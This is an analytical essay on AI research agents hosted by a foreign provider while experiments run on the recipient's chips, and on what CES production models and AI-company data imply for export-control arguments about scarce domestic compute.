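# Research Agents Hosted Abroad and the Limits of Scarce Domestic Compute

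## How hosted research agents work, and the argument they put in question

An AI research agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act on a computer. It can read files, write and run code, start an experiment and choose the next one based on the results. AI developers now use these agents for AI research itself, including preparing training data, changing training algorithms and testing the resulting models. An agent needs chips to run its language model and chips to run its experiments. The two sets of chips can be in different countries and have different owners.

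Advanced AI chips are scarce in much of the world, and in China partly because the US government restricts their export. A country or company with few chips (the recipient) can use hosted research agents, which work for it while their models run on the servers of a foreign company or state (the provider). The recipient keeps its own chips for experiments. This arrangement complicates the compute-scarcity argument, a common view that a recipient with little compute (computing capacity) could do little with AI research labor even if that labor became cheap and plentiful.

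### The path of one research task

Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, sells a service built on this division. Its *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a design that separates a "brain" from its "hands". The brain is the model plus its harness, the program that repeatedly calls the model and passes on its commands. The hands are a sandbox, a closed-off environment where those commands run. The brain sends the sandbox only the name of a tool and an input, and gets back a string of text. The harness works the same way wherever the sandbox is. In May 2026, Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* announced that customers could put the sandbox on their own machines and choose how much hardware to give it, while Anthropic continued to run the agent loop.

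A real research task makes the traffic easier to follow. In *Athanor*, a project of ByteDance and three American universities, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave four Claude Opus 5.5 agents 104 hours and an eight-GPU server each to turn Qwen3-4B-Base, a small raw language model, into a useful general assistant. Their harness, Claude Code, runs on the user's machine, but the model runs on the provider's servers wherever the harness is. One agent found that its half-trained model fell into loops of repeated text whenever it had to pick the most likely next word at every step, as most of the tests required.

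The task begins with a request that contains only text. In Athanor, the goal was one sentence asking for the highest possible score on a set of tests. In the managed service, according to Anthropic's *Self-hosted sandboxes*, the customer opens a session and Anthropic places it in a queue. The worker, a small program on the customer's hardware, then claims the session and downloads the agent's packaged instructions and stored notes. By this point, instructions have crossed the border in both directions, and neither side has done much computing.

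Next, the model reasons on the provider's chips. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and training reinforces the answers that score well, had not stopped the loops. The agent worked out that this was because the practice answers were generated with some randomness, which makes loops rare. It therefore rewrote the training program so that a quarter of the practice answers were generated by always choosing the most likely next word. The provider sent back a command and some code.

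The command then runs on the recipient's machines. In Athanor, the median reinforcement-learning job took 1.6 hours and a full evaluation took another 26 minutes, compared with four seconds for a turn of the agent's own work. While a job runs, nothing has to cross the border, and the waiting agent uses no tokens, the units of text that providers bill for.

Finally, the worker sends the result back to the model as text, including scores, log lines and perhaps a few sample answers. With the change and a rebuilt set of practice problems, the agent's next model scored 57.3 points, up from 49.7. The agent shared the idea with its teammates, and the cycle began again.

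The recipient's files and code repositories stay at home, but the provider receives whatever the agent has to look at, which is a small fraction of the total. In the first six hours, each Athanor agent read between 30 and 70 excerpts from a pool of about 384 million rows of data. Over the whole campaign, the agents made 8,243 calls to the model and sent about 30 million tokens that the provider's cache did not already hold, or roughly a hundred megabytes of text at four characters per token. By comparison, one copy of the model they were training takes about eight gigabytes. So datasets and model weights can stay with the recipient, while the provider receives the hypotheses, code and scores, which are arguably more revealing. Anthropic's *Data usage* gives 30 days as the standard period for which it keeps such material from commercial users of Claude Code.

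Anthropic's *Security model*, however, places the company's security boundary at the customer's sandbox. Anthropic does not inspect the software inside and cannot see what the worker does with a session's content after delivery. A provider can thus know which experiments its agents proposed and how they turned out without knowing what the recipient later builds from them. The provider can also end the service at any time, but the recipient then loses the agents' labor and keeps the code, models and logs.

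### Inference, experiments and training

Three uses of compute are relevant here. Inference compute is used to run an existing model, in this case the one that drives the agents. Experimental compute is used to test research ideas, including through trial training runs and their evaluations. Training compute is used for the final run that produces a finished model.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes experimental, inference and training compute because a shortage of each slows progress in a different place. In its model, experimental compute, inference compute, human researchers and the abilities of existing AI all help to find better algorithms. Training compute then combines with those algorithms to produce a more capable model. With too little inference compute, even an excellent AI researcher gets little done. A shortage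 of experimental compute matters most if AI ability and experiments are strong complements, so that more of one is worth little without the other. With too little training compute, good algorithms can't be turned into a good model. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on the share of research spending that goes to inference.

The categories sort chips by purpose, not by the type of calculation. In Athanor, evaluation took 22% of the available GPU hours and generating sample answers for further training took 17%. Both are technically inference, but both use the model under study, so they count as experimental compute. Renting an agent does not by itself shift this work to the provider. Experiments and training are also harder to separate at small scale. Athanor's winning model came straight out of the search, with no separate final run, whereas a frontier developer would normally test its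 ideas on smaller models first and then commit a large block of chips to training the final one.

Judging by prices, the agents' inference takes less hardware than the experiments they run. Zhou and colleagues put inference at $1,074 in list prices and GPU time at about $10,800 in rental prices, so inference was 9% of the total. The share varies with the work. *AlphaLab* (Hogan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a Morgan Stanley system that runs machine-learning experiments on its own. Each campaign used $150–200 of calls to hosted models and ran experiments on four H100 GPUs for about 40 hours. Those GPUs would cost about $560 at the rental price used for Athanor, which makes inference a fifth to a quarter of the total. Prices are a rough guide to hardware, because list prices reflect the provider's margin and its savings from serving many customers at once. Both projects also trained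 very small models. Larger ones would need more GPU time per experiment for the same amount of inference.

### What the compute-scarcity argument claims

Anthropic, which sells hosted agents, makes a forceful version of the argument in *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition between the United States and China. The company grants that talent, data and algorithmic advances all matter, but holds that "each of those inputs is irrelevant if the compute is insufficient". Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers it discusses and wants tighter export controls, so the paper is advocacy. Its reasoning is explicit, though, and together with similar writing it contains three claims that can be true or false independently of one another.

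One argument is that the recipient cannot run the agents. ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20*, a newsletter article in favor of stopping sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, relies on this. It argues that when AI research is automated, inference capacity is a main factor in how fast AI advances, and small early leads in capacity can compound.

Another is that the recipient cannot run the experiments the agents propose. Anthropic argues in its paper that better algorithms multiply the value of compute but do not replace it. It adds that finding them takes a lot of compute, so a developer with more chips runs more experiments and finds more of them.

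The remaining claim, that the recipient cannot train the resulting models, is stronger than the evidence supports. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) compares chips to factory equipment. A firm with few production lines can still make one flagship product, though not many, and export controls likewise constrain a whole industry more than any single training run. A recipient with scarce compute may be able to train one strong model but not to train several, or to serve one to millions of users.

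Writers on export controls seldom separate these claims. The Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, lists larger training runs, more experiments and wider deployment in a single sentence as the things that compute makes possible. For these writers' purposes the distinction hardly matters, because a chip withheld from a country is unavailable for all three.

Scarce domestic compute does not stop a recipient from running hosted research agents, because the models run on the provider's chips. The recipient needs a network connection, money and permission. The Anthropic paper predicts that frontier models will help build their own successors and concludes that a lead in compute will compound into a lead in algorithms. That reasoning assumes each side does research with its own models, but a recipient with hosted agents uses the other side's best model. Its research labor improves whenever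 the provider releases a better one, regardless of what its own chips can train.

Freeing domestic chips is the smaller part of the gain from hosting agents abroad. If running the agents at home would have taken a tenth of the recipient's research hardware, hosting them increases the hardware available for experiments by about 11%. The agents' labor could matter far more, since its quality now matches that of the provider's best public model and its quantity is limited mainly by the recipient's budget.

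The value of the extra labor depends on the claim about experiments, which hosting does not affect. In Athanor, the agents' sessions spent 87% of their time waiting for jobs to finish, while GPUs sat idle waiting for their agents for less than 1% of GPU hours. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) is a case study of a ten-week project in which, similarly, about 90% of the time went to training or queueing for hardware and 10% to activity by the agent. More agents on the same GPUs could hardly have run more experiments in either project, but they might have chosen better ones. Zhou and colleagues found that their four agents settled on one recipe early and tested few alternatives, which suggests that the choice of experiments could be improved even when their number is fixed. Waiting times do not show how much a better choice is worth, but economists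 have built formal models of that quantity.

The claim about training partly depends on the one about experiments. Cunningham and colleagues define algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. If hosted agents helped a recipient double its efficiency, its chips could train a model that previously required twice as many. But the recipient must first find the improvement with its limited experimental compute, and a provider that finds the same improvement can apply it to a much larger stock of chips. The recipient could therefore reach the provider's earlier level without closing the gap.

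### Alternatives to hosting

A recipient could instead run an open-weight model, one whose parameters are public, on domestic chips. Nothing then crosses the border and no foreign company can end the arrangement, but the claim about running agents applies again in full. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), a study of agents that operate ordinary computer programs, each locally served model handled one task at a time on eight GPUs, so 32 parallel tasks occupied up to 256 GPUs. Agents reached through a provider's interface needed none. The 256-GPU figure is close to a worst case, because a well-run server answers many requests at once. *AIProver* (2026), a system that translates research mathematics into a form that computers can check, used less hardware. Serving its open-weight model took two H100 GPUs, reserved for three days, while the hosted agents used on their own required no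 such reservation. A reservation costs the same whether or not the agents are busy, and research agents are idle much of the time, whereas a large provider can fill one customer's pauses with another's work.

The other drawback of open-weight models is lower quality. In May 2026 Anthropic cited estimates that American frontier systems were at least several months ahead of the best Chinese ones, and observed that Chinese developers were starting to keep their strongest models private. A recipient that relies on open weights may therefore be using research agents that are less capable than the best available.

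The opposite choice is to let the provider host the experiments too. Anthropic already does part of this. According to its *Cloud environment setup*, every session in the standard version of its service gets its own Linux container on Anthropic's side. The web version of Claude Code also copies the user's code repository to a virtual machine that Anthropic manages. Containers for editing and running code have far less computing power than a training cluster, but outside companies that supply sandboxes for these agents, such as Modal, offer GPUs on demand. With enough of these GPUs, the claim about experiments would fail as well, and with still more, so would the claim about training. But the recipient would then be renting the chips whose scarcity was the argument's premise. It would also have handed over its code and data, and whoever ran the machines could meter or stop each experiment.

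| Arrangement | Chips that run the agents | Chips that run the experiments | What the provider receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted agents | Provider's | Recipient's | Prompts, commands and results |
| Open-weight model at home | Recipient's | Recipient's | Nothing |
| Hosted agents and experiments | Provider's | Provider's or a third party's | Code, data and results |

The difference between these arrangements matters when a leading AI state offers others access to its models in return for restraint, such as a promise to follow common safety rules or forgo certain training runs. Clare, Manning and Dennis, in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, distinguish sharing access to AI systems from sharing the resources to develop them, such as compute and expertise, and warn that recipients may come to depend on the states that supply them. Hosted research agents could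 fall into either category. If experiments and training runs remain out of reach, a provider can offer agents widely without helping anyone build a rival model, and a state that wants its own frontier AI has little reason to make concessions for them. If abundant labor can make up for scarce chips, the offer is much more valuable to the recipient and riskier for the provider, which can later withdraw the agents but not the algorithms they have already found.

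## Economic models of abundant labor on fixed hardware

The question of what extra research labor is worth on a fixed stock of chips comes from a different debate, about whether AI could set off a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and improve their own algorithms faster and faster without new hardware. Sceptics reply that progress would soon stall because researchers must test their ideas and tests take compute. The models from this debate fit a recipient of hosted agents rather well. Its agents run on chips abroad, so its labor can grow a great deal while its own hardware stays the same, whereas the developer in the original scenario has to run its agents and experiments on the same chips.

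### The production function and its ceilings

Both camps have mostly argued over one formula, the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) production function, which economists use to relate output to labor and capital. Tom Davidson applied it to AI research in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note that he describes as rough. With experimental compute as E and research labor as N, the formula is:

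Y = [αE^ρ + (1−α)N^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is the pace of algorithmic progress. Both inputs are measured as multiples of their starting amounts, so E = N = 1 gives Y = 1, today's pace. The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets how much each input matters at the start, when 1% more compute raises the pace by α% and 1% more labor raises it by (1−α)%. Davidson uses α = 0.5 throughout.

The substitution parameter ρ determines what happens further from the starting point. At ρ = 1, labor replaces compute at a constant rate. At ρ = 0, the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas function, E^α × N^(1−α), in which every doubling of labor speeds research up by the same factor. Below zero, the two inputs are complements. Economists often quote the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1−ρ), instead of ρ. An elasticity of 0.7 corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4.

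When ρ is negative, N^ρ shrinks towards zero as labor grows, which leaves a ceiling of α^(1/ρ) × E. With α = 0.5 and today's compute, research can never go faster than 2 times today's pace at ρ = −1, about 6 times at −0.4, or 32 times at −0.2. At ρ = 0 there is no ceiling. Doubling the number of chips would double any of these limits, but more or smarter labor would not raise them.

The limits are a poor guide to how quickly research approaches them. The table gives the pace of research as a multiple of today's, for α = 0.5 and unchanged compute.

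| ρ | 10 times the labor | 100 times | 1,000 times | Unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2.00 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 2.45 | 3.92 | 4.85 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 2.77 | 5.99 | 10.4 | 32 |
| 0 | 3.16 | 10 | 31.6 | No ceiling |

With ten times the labor, results differ by less than a factor of two across the whole range of ρ, so a recipient that rents a moderate number of agents can expect a useful gain whichever camp is right. With a thousand times the labor, they differ by a factor of sixteen. Labor on that scale is plausible. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that once AI reaches expert level at today's running costs, one frontier developer's compute could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands that the largest developers now employ.

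Sceptics prefer a value of 0.7, which is the economists Oberfield and Raval's estimate of the elasticity of substitution between labor and capital in American manufacturing. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* cites this estimate and argues that such strong complementarity would make a software-only acceleration fizzle out before efficiency had improved tenfold, but concedes that nobody has a good estimate for AI research itself. Davidson puts the economic estimates of ρ at between −1.2 and −0.15, which implies ceilings from about 2 to 100. Direct measurement has not narrowed this range much. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) fitted two versions of the formula to data from AI companies and got opposite answers.

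### Hosted agents and home-run agents compared

Suppose ρ = −0.4 and a recipient starts with E = N = 1. It rents agents that raise its research labor to N = 10 and keeps all its chips for experiments, so E stays at 1. Then E^ρ is 1, N^ρ is about 0.40, and their average is about 0.70. Raising that average to the power 1/ρ, which is −2.5, gives a pace of about 2.45.

Suppose the recipient instead runs the same labor on its own chips and this takes 30% of them, an agent share of s = 0.3. E falls to 0.7, and the same calculation gives a pace of about 1.89. In this example, hosting the agents abroad leaves the recipient with 43% more hardware for experiments but makes research only 30% faster, because labor does not grow along with the chips.

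Whatever the values of ρ and α, hosting the same labor abroad can multiply a recipient's pace by at most 1/(1−s), where s is the share of its compute that the agents would use at home. The formula has constant returns to scale, so losing a fraction s of both compute and labor would reduce the pace by exactly that fraction. Running the agents at home takes up the same fraction of compute but leaves labor unchanged, so it reduces the pace by no more than that. The limit is 1.43 for an agent share of 30% and 2 for 50%. When ρ is negative, the gain approaches this limit as labor becomes abundant, because the pace then depends almost entirely on compute.

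Inference took 9% of Athanor's bill, and at that share the limit would be about 1.1. Freed chips alone could transform a recipient's research only if the agent share were very high.

Any larger gain has to come from labor the recipient could not have run at all. Suppose 30% of its chips would run only a fifth as many agents as before, so N = 2. Its pace at home would then be 1.12, and renting agents to reach N = 10 would multiply that pace by about 2.2. Extra labor would account for a factor of roughly 1.7 and freed hardware for the remaining 1.3.

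A shortfall of this kind can arise from too few chips or from a worse model. Cunningham and colleagues treat effective AI labor as K × C^γ, where K is inference compute, C is the model's capability and γ measures how far capability makes up for compute. They derive C from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and put γ at roughly 0.15 to 0.3. At those values, one extra point on the index has the same effect as running 16–35% more agents. If a recipient's best domestic model scored five points below the hosted one, the recipient would need between 2 and 4.5 times the inference compute to produce the same labor. The estimate is shaky because it combines two studies of different tasks and model generations.

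The expression may also understate the value of quality, because it implies that enough copies of a weak model can always equal a strong one. Tadepalli disputes this in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), using the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Under the standard assumption, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford. If that is wrong, a recipient limited to a weaker model cannot close the gap by adding chips, and some of what hosted agents offer has no domestic substitute.

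### A recipient with a tenth of the leader's chips

The compute-scarcity argument concerns a recipient that starts well behind, whereas the comparison so far has been between two ways of using the same hardware. If the leader starts with E = N = 1 and the recipient has a tenth of the leader's experimental compute but unlimited hosted labor, the recipient's ceilings are a tenth of those given earlier. At ρ = −0.4, the ceiling is about 0.57 of the leader's starting pace, so no amount of labor would let the recipient do research as fast as the leader did before either had extra agents. At ρ = −0.2, the ceiling is 3.2 times the leader's starting pace.

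Adding labor can fully offset a tenfold shortage of chips only if ρ is above about −0.3. To match the leader's starting pace, the recipient would need 10 times the leader's starting labor at ρ = 0 and about 80 times at ρ = −0.2.

The leader also has agents. If its labor is unlimited too, its speed ceiling is ten times the recipient's, and the recipient again moves at one tenth of the leader's speed for every negative ρ. Abundant labor therefore helps the recipient catch up to where the leader used to be, but when both have it, it does not improve the recipient's pace relative to the leader's.

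Between these extremes, hosting narrows the gap somewhat. At ρ = −0.4, a leader with N = 10 moves at a speed of 2.45. If a recipient with a tenth of the chips ran agents at home in the same proportion, it would also have a tenth of the labor and move a tenth as fast. If it instead rented as much labor as the leader uses, it would reach 0.39, or 16% of the leader's speed. The gain from renting fades as both sides add labor. It lasts only at ρ = 0, where the recipient stays at 32% of the leader's speed however much labor both have.

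If the provider fears that the recipient will reach some dangerous level of ability, the recipient's absolute pace matters most, and hosted agents could raise it severalfold. The relative pace is more reassuring for a provider that mainly wants to stay ahead.

These figures are also more sensitive to α, the weight on compute, than the debate suggests. Davidson calls α less important than ρ, but the ceiling is α^(1/ρ), so raising α to 2/3 lowers the limits from 5.7 and 32 to 2.8 and 7.6. The recipient with a tenth of the chips then reaches at most 0.28 or 0.76 of the leader's starting pace, falling short even at ρ = −0.2.

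There are reasons to think α is above one half. Cunningham and colleagues show that when a developer minimizes its costs, each input's share of spending equals its elasticity, the percentage by which research effort grows when that input grows by 1%. If experiments and labor were the only inputs, a developer that spent two thirds of its research budget on experiments would have an α of about 2/3.

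Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* argues that AI companies are shorter on compute for experiments than on researchers. It quotes a member of Google DeepMind's Gemini team who guessed that ten times the compute would make the program about five times faster. With α = 0.5, the formula gives a speedup of at most 3.2 times for any ρ of zero or below. Matching the guess at ρ = −0.2 requires an α of about 0.75, which lowers the maximum speedup from extra labor from 32 times to about 4. One researcher's guess is weak evidence, and the Gemini program includes large training runs as well as experiments. But a recipient that relied on the ceiling of 32 would depend as much on an α that Davidson chose for convenience as on any estimate of ρ.

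### Objections to the ceiling

Davidson sets out the ceilings to argue against the low ones. He thinks ρ for AI research most likely lies between −0.2 and 0, and several of his reasons apply differently to a recipient than to a leader.

The economic estimates of ρ come from settings in which the ratio of labor to capital varied by about a factor of two, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by several orders of magnitude. Nobody has tested the formula over such a range, and economists like it partly for its mathematical properties. Estimates over longer periods also tend to give higher values of ρ. Davidson cites the economist Charles Jones's hypothesis that a sudden influx of workers soon runs short of equipment, but that people eventually invent production methods suited to the new mix of labor and equipment. Fast-thinking AI researchers might reorganize their work in days or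 weeks.

The formula is also symmetric in labor and compute, so it limits the gains from adding either one alone. At ρ = −0.4, a developer with a fixed research staff could never progress more than about six times faster, however many chips it bought. This is awkward because the compute behind AI experiments has grown far more than the number of researchers since the early 2010s, and developers still pay heavily for more of both.

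Some doubts about extrapolation weaken the case for labor. Chan and colleagues observe that economists have checked models of research against growth rates of a few percent a year, and that in the limit some of these models turn infinite labor into infinite progress in finite time. Real research includes problems that people must solve in sequence and hardware that runs only so fast. Epoch AI points out that software libraries and coding tools had already automated much of the programming in research without dramatically accelerating it. That observation is now dated, since AI systems write most of the code at the leading companies. The dispute matters less for a recipient deciding whether to rent ten times its present labor, because that requires only a modest extrapolation.

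A further objection is that experiments need less compute as algorithms improve. Chips matter because they run experiments, and when algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. On this view, a recipient's E grows with each improvement the agents find instead of staying fixed.

Sceptics can answer that only near-frontier experiments count, such as those that use 1% of a developer's compute, and that their number does not rise. Davidson replies that researchers may be able to extrapolate from ever smaller trials. He adds that algorithmic progress did not slow over the past decade, even though the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell because the largest training runs grew faster than the total supply of AI compute.

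The sceptics have evidence on the first of these. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, by a research team at the University of Chicago, found that the largest past algorithmic advances had needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. Chan and colleagues add that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for experiments and for full training runs in the same proportion. If developers use the saved compute to train at a larger effective scale, and experiments must keep up with that scale, the bottleneck remains. Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed, because small experiments may reveal little about the largest models, but researchers already extrapolate successfully from very small ones.

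In the near-frontier version of the argument, if what matters is an experiment's size relative to the developer's own largest training run, then a recipient with a tenth of the leader's chips that also trains models with a tenth of the compute can run just as many relevant experiments as the leader. It would be short of training compute rather than experimental compute, and its discoveries would be about smaller models. It would be short of experimental compute only if it wanted to learn what works at the leader's scale.

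The next objection is that estimates of ρ measure the effect of adding workers to a firm, not of making workers smarter or faster. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster AI would advance if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one rather than its median one. Their median answer was six times. That is slightly above the ceiling for unlimited labor at ρ = −0.4, so either the guess is too high, ρ is closer to zero, or talent does something other than add to N.

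Abundant labor could make each experiment more informative, which amounts to multiplying E. The benchmark *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures this effect. AI models and human experts designed experiments for eight AI research problems, and a separate coding agent ran them on a single GPU. *TasteVal* defines a researcher's skill by how much computing time they need to reach a given score. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, matched the scores of the best human attempts 2.3 times as efficiently.

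A multiplier on E raises the ceiling itself. If 2.3 applied to all of a recipient's experiments, the recipient's ceiling at ρ = −0.4 with a tenth of the chips would rise from 0.57 to 1.3 times the leader's starting pace. The measurement does not fully support that assumption, because its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37 and the tasks come with fast, reliable scoring. The multiplier also refers to time on the same hardware. Halving the time on one GPU differs from halving the number of GPUs, because a longer sequence of experiments allows more rounds of learning, while a larger cluster allows more trials in each round. A recipient short of chips may be limited more by cluster size than by time.

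The leader can use equally skilled agents, so better judgment raises both ceilings without changing their ratio. Experiment design can also improve only so much. In the sceptics' simplest argument, researchers eventually learn as much as they can from each experiment while ideas keep getting harder to find, so progress on fixed hardware slows. The ceilings in the formula are therefore the fastest speeds research could reach now, and the formula does not show that research could sustain them.

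Davidson gives the most weight to a last group of reasons, which concern routes to better AI that need few large experiments. The CES formula treats research as a chain only as strong as its weakest link, but developers may have several routes and need only one to work. They might extrapolate from small trials, write better software around an existing model, or have a model generate data for its successor. Each route has its own ρ, and researchers with plenty of labor and few chips would choose the route with the most favorable ρ.

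He also offers a thought experiment, which he believes came from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt. An unlimited number of AI researchers could simulate an experiment by doing a neural network's arithmetic in their heads, so in principle labor can replace compute completely. Hosted agents that did this would really be running the recipient's experiments on the provider's chips, extremely inefficiently.

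One good route may not be enough, according to the part of Cunningham and colleagues' model that deals with uneven progress. If building an AI system involves two necessary processes that each use half the compute, and AI agents can improve only one of them, then even reducing that one's compute use to zero only doubles overall efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues expect agents to help most where results take little compute to verify, such as in making a trained model run faster, and least with new architectures, where tests take a lot. Some of the easily tested improvements also have hard limits, since code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at best double its speed. Hosted agents would then give a recipient a valuable but temporary burst of progress, until the compute-intensive experiments held it back again.

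Davidson's preferred range for ρ rests on a judgment about the top speed. From conversations with AI researchers about what abundant labor could do, he finds a limit below 10 times today's pace implausible and a limit below 30 times somewhat implausible. He expects estimates from manufacturing to exaggerate the bottleneck, because AI researchers can run smaller experiments or stop bad ones early, and a washing-machine factory has no equivalent. He grants that a sceptic could accept a low top speed. If a recipient has a tenth of the leader's chips, a top speed of 10 is exactly what it would need for unlimited labor to bring it up to the leader's present pace. Davidson's intuition about the leader therefore implies that labor could, in principle, overcome a tenfold shortage of experimental compute.

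He is less certain about the explosion itself, giving a 10–40% chance that software progress could, despite compute bottlenecks, add the equivalent of a 100,000-fold increase in training compute within a year. He thinks values of ρ between −0.2 and 0 differ little until labor has grown by about five orders of magnitude. This understates the difference, since the table shows a threefold gap after labor has grown by only three orders of magnitude. But hosted agents can be well worth having even at values of ρ that would rule out an explosion.

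### Why the two kinds of compute need separate terms

The CES formula takes the amount of labor as given. Artificial labor runs on chips, so a model needs separate terms for those chips and the ones that run experiments. Cunningham and colleagues use E for experimental compute and K for inference compute.

Separating the two kinds of compute matters for Cunningham and colleagues' central question, which is how strong the loop is from better algorithms to better AI and back. They multiply the elasticities along the loop, and a shortage of either kind of compute can weaken it. They decline to choose a formula such as CES for combining research inputs, because nobody understands the returns to intelligence well enough. Instead, they argue for measuring how much research effort grows when AI improves.

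Their rough calibration suggests that acceleration becomes self-sustaining once each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raises research effort by 15%. They estimate that each point has raised it by about 9% since coding agents arrived, but that estimate relies on a fourfold speedup reported by Anthropic's staff, which they consider too high. They also think the percentage is rising.

When a recipient uses hosted agents, K and the agents' capability belong to the provider, while E, training compute and the resulting algorithms belong to the recipient. If the recipient finds a better algorithm, its own model improves, but its research agents do not, because they still run on the provider's model. The discovery speeds up later research only by reducing the compute that experiments need, at least until the recipient's own model is good enough to replace the hosted one. An economic model with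 a single quantity called "compute" could not represent this, because it would treat a recipient with few chips and many rented agents the same as one with few chips and few agents.

The original calibration left out research judgment. Jaffe and Sherburn add it as a second channel, through which a better model gets more out of each unit of experimental compute. On their benchmark, the multiplier has doubled with every 4.6 points on the index since December 2025, or about 15% per point. They calculate that if AI directs all experiments and no research money goes to people, progress becomes self-sustaining for any γ above roughly 0.21, which covers most of the range from 0.15 to 0.3. But if a third of the spending still goes to human researchers, the result holds only in the upper half of that range, and it fails altogether once experiments take more than about 30% of spending.

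This second channel matters more to a recipient because it acts on the input the recipient lacks and brings gains with each new model the provider releases. At the benchmark's rate, improving the hosted agents by about 15 points would offset a tenfold shortage of experimental compute, relative to the leader's starting position. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. The calculation assumes that gains on small, tidy problems carry over to frontier research, and that agents get better at choosing problems, which the benchmark leaves out, as fast as they get better at designing experiments.

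Some models omit experimental compute. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* models research effort as the efficiency of AI systems multiplied by the compute that runs them. In this model, progress accelerates if a given percentage increase in effort yields a larger percentage improvement in software. According to the article, the model overstates the case for acceleration if experiments are important and software progress does not greatly reduce the compute they need.

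Tadepalli offers a more detailed model of the same kind. Research consists of many complementary tasks. AI can do a share of them that grows as models become more capable, and people do the rest. The AI researchers run on a fixed stock of compute, and better efficiency lets more of them run on it. An explosion requires both the share of tasks and the efficiency to grow fast enough, because neither can make up for the other. It occurs in 49% of the simulations, and slow growth in efficiency prevents it more often than slow growth in the share of tasks.

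Compute in this model means only inference compute, so Tadepalli states that the model cannot show when a lack of experimental or training compute would prevent an explosion. This restriction is decisive for a recipient because inference compute is what hosting supplies. With unlimited inference compute, the only remaining limit in the model is the work that people must still do. At Tadepalli's elasticity of 0.61 between tasks, research capacity could rise about sixfold if AI could perform half of all tasks, and about 370-fold if it could perform nine tenths. Those figures would be the same whether a recipient had a hundred GPUs for experiments or a hundred thousand. They describe how much labor a recipient might obtain, which is N in the CES formula. Calculating how fast its algorithms would improve also requires E, α and ρ.

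## Statistical estimates from the history of AI companies

The value of hosted labor in the CES formula depends heavily on ρ, and most estimates of ρ come from factory data. Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate it from data on AI companies. Their panel covers OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Each of its 27 observations covers one company in one year, and 11 are for DeepMind.

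### How prices identify the elasticity

Whitfill and Wu had no trial in which a company varied its researchers and its chips separately, so they worked from what the companies bought. When compute gets cheaper relative to wages, a company that wants a given amount of research at the lowest cost will use more compute per researcher. How far it shifts depends on how well one input replaces the other. In the notation used so far, the relationship is:

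log(E/N) = σ log(w/r) + constant

Here w is the average wage, r is the price of compute and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which equals 1/(1−ρ). Suppose the price of compute halves while wages stay the same. At σ = 1, the company doubles its compute per researcher and divides its budget as before. At σ = 2, it quadruples its compute per researcher. At σ = 0, it keeps compute per researcher the same, because each researcher can use only a fixed amount. When σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so adding labor without adding compute can raise output only up to a limit.

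AI companies publish little of the necessary data. Whitfill and Wu took headcounts from the business database PitchBook, training compute from Epoch AI's list of notable models and compute prices from cloud rental rates. They used company accounts for total pay at DeepMind up to 2023 and at OpenAI from 2016 to 2018, and estimated other wages from job advertisements, salary websites and visa records. Their only source for experimental compute was a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024, which they used to set experimental compute at one third of training compute for every company in every year.

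If the headcount always includes the same share of sales staff, or the one-third ratio is always wrong by the same factor, only the constant in the equation changes, not σ. An error that drifts over the decade does bias σ. The one-third ratio is the weakest input, since Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs.

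### Why the same data give opposite answers

With raw compute as the input, Whitfill and Wu estimate σ at 2.58, which makes labor and compute strong substitutes (ρ ≈ 0.61). When they also account for the size of each company's training runs, the estimate falls to −0.10. The economic model does not allow a negative elasticity, but the figure is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value for perfect complements.

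The two versions differ in what they count as an experiment. The raw-compute version treats a given amount of compute as equally useful for research in 2014 and in 2024. In the frontier-experiments version, only near-frontier experiments count, and they need more compute as a company's largest models grow. The input is then the number of such experiments a company can run, x × E/T, where T is training compute and x measures how much researchers can learn from smaller trials. The equation gains a term:

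log(E/N) = σ log(w/r) + (1−σ) log T + constant

The same purchases can give very different estimates of σ, depending on whether the input is measured as compute or as near-frontier experiments. Suppose, with invented numbers, that compute becomes 10 times cheaper, wages stay the same and a company raises its compute per researcher 100-fold. Use has risen 100-fold in response to a tenfold fall in price, so σ is 2. Now suppose the company's training runs grew 1,000-fold over the same period. A near-frontier experiment takes 1,000 times the compute at a tenth of the price, so it costs 100 times as much, and the company runs a tenth as many per researcher. Use has fallen only tenfold in response to a 100-fold rise in price, so σ is 0.5.

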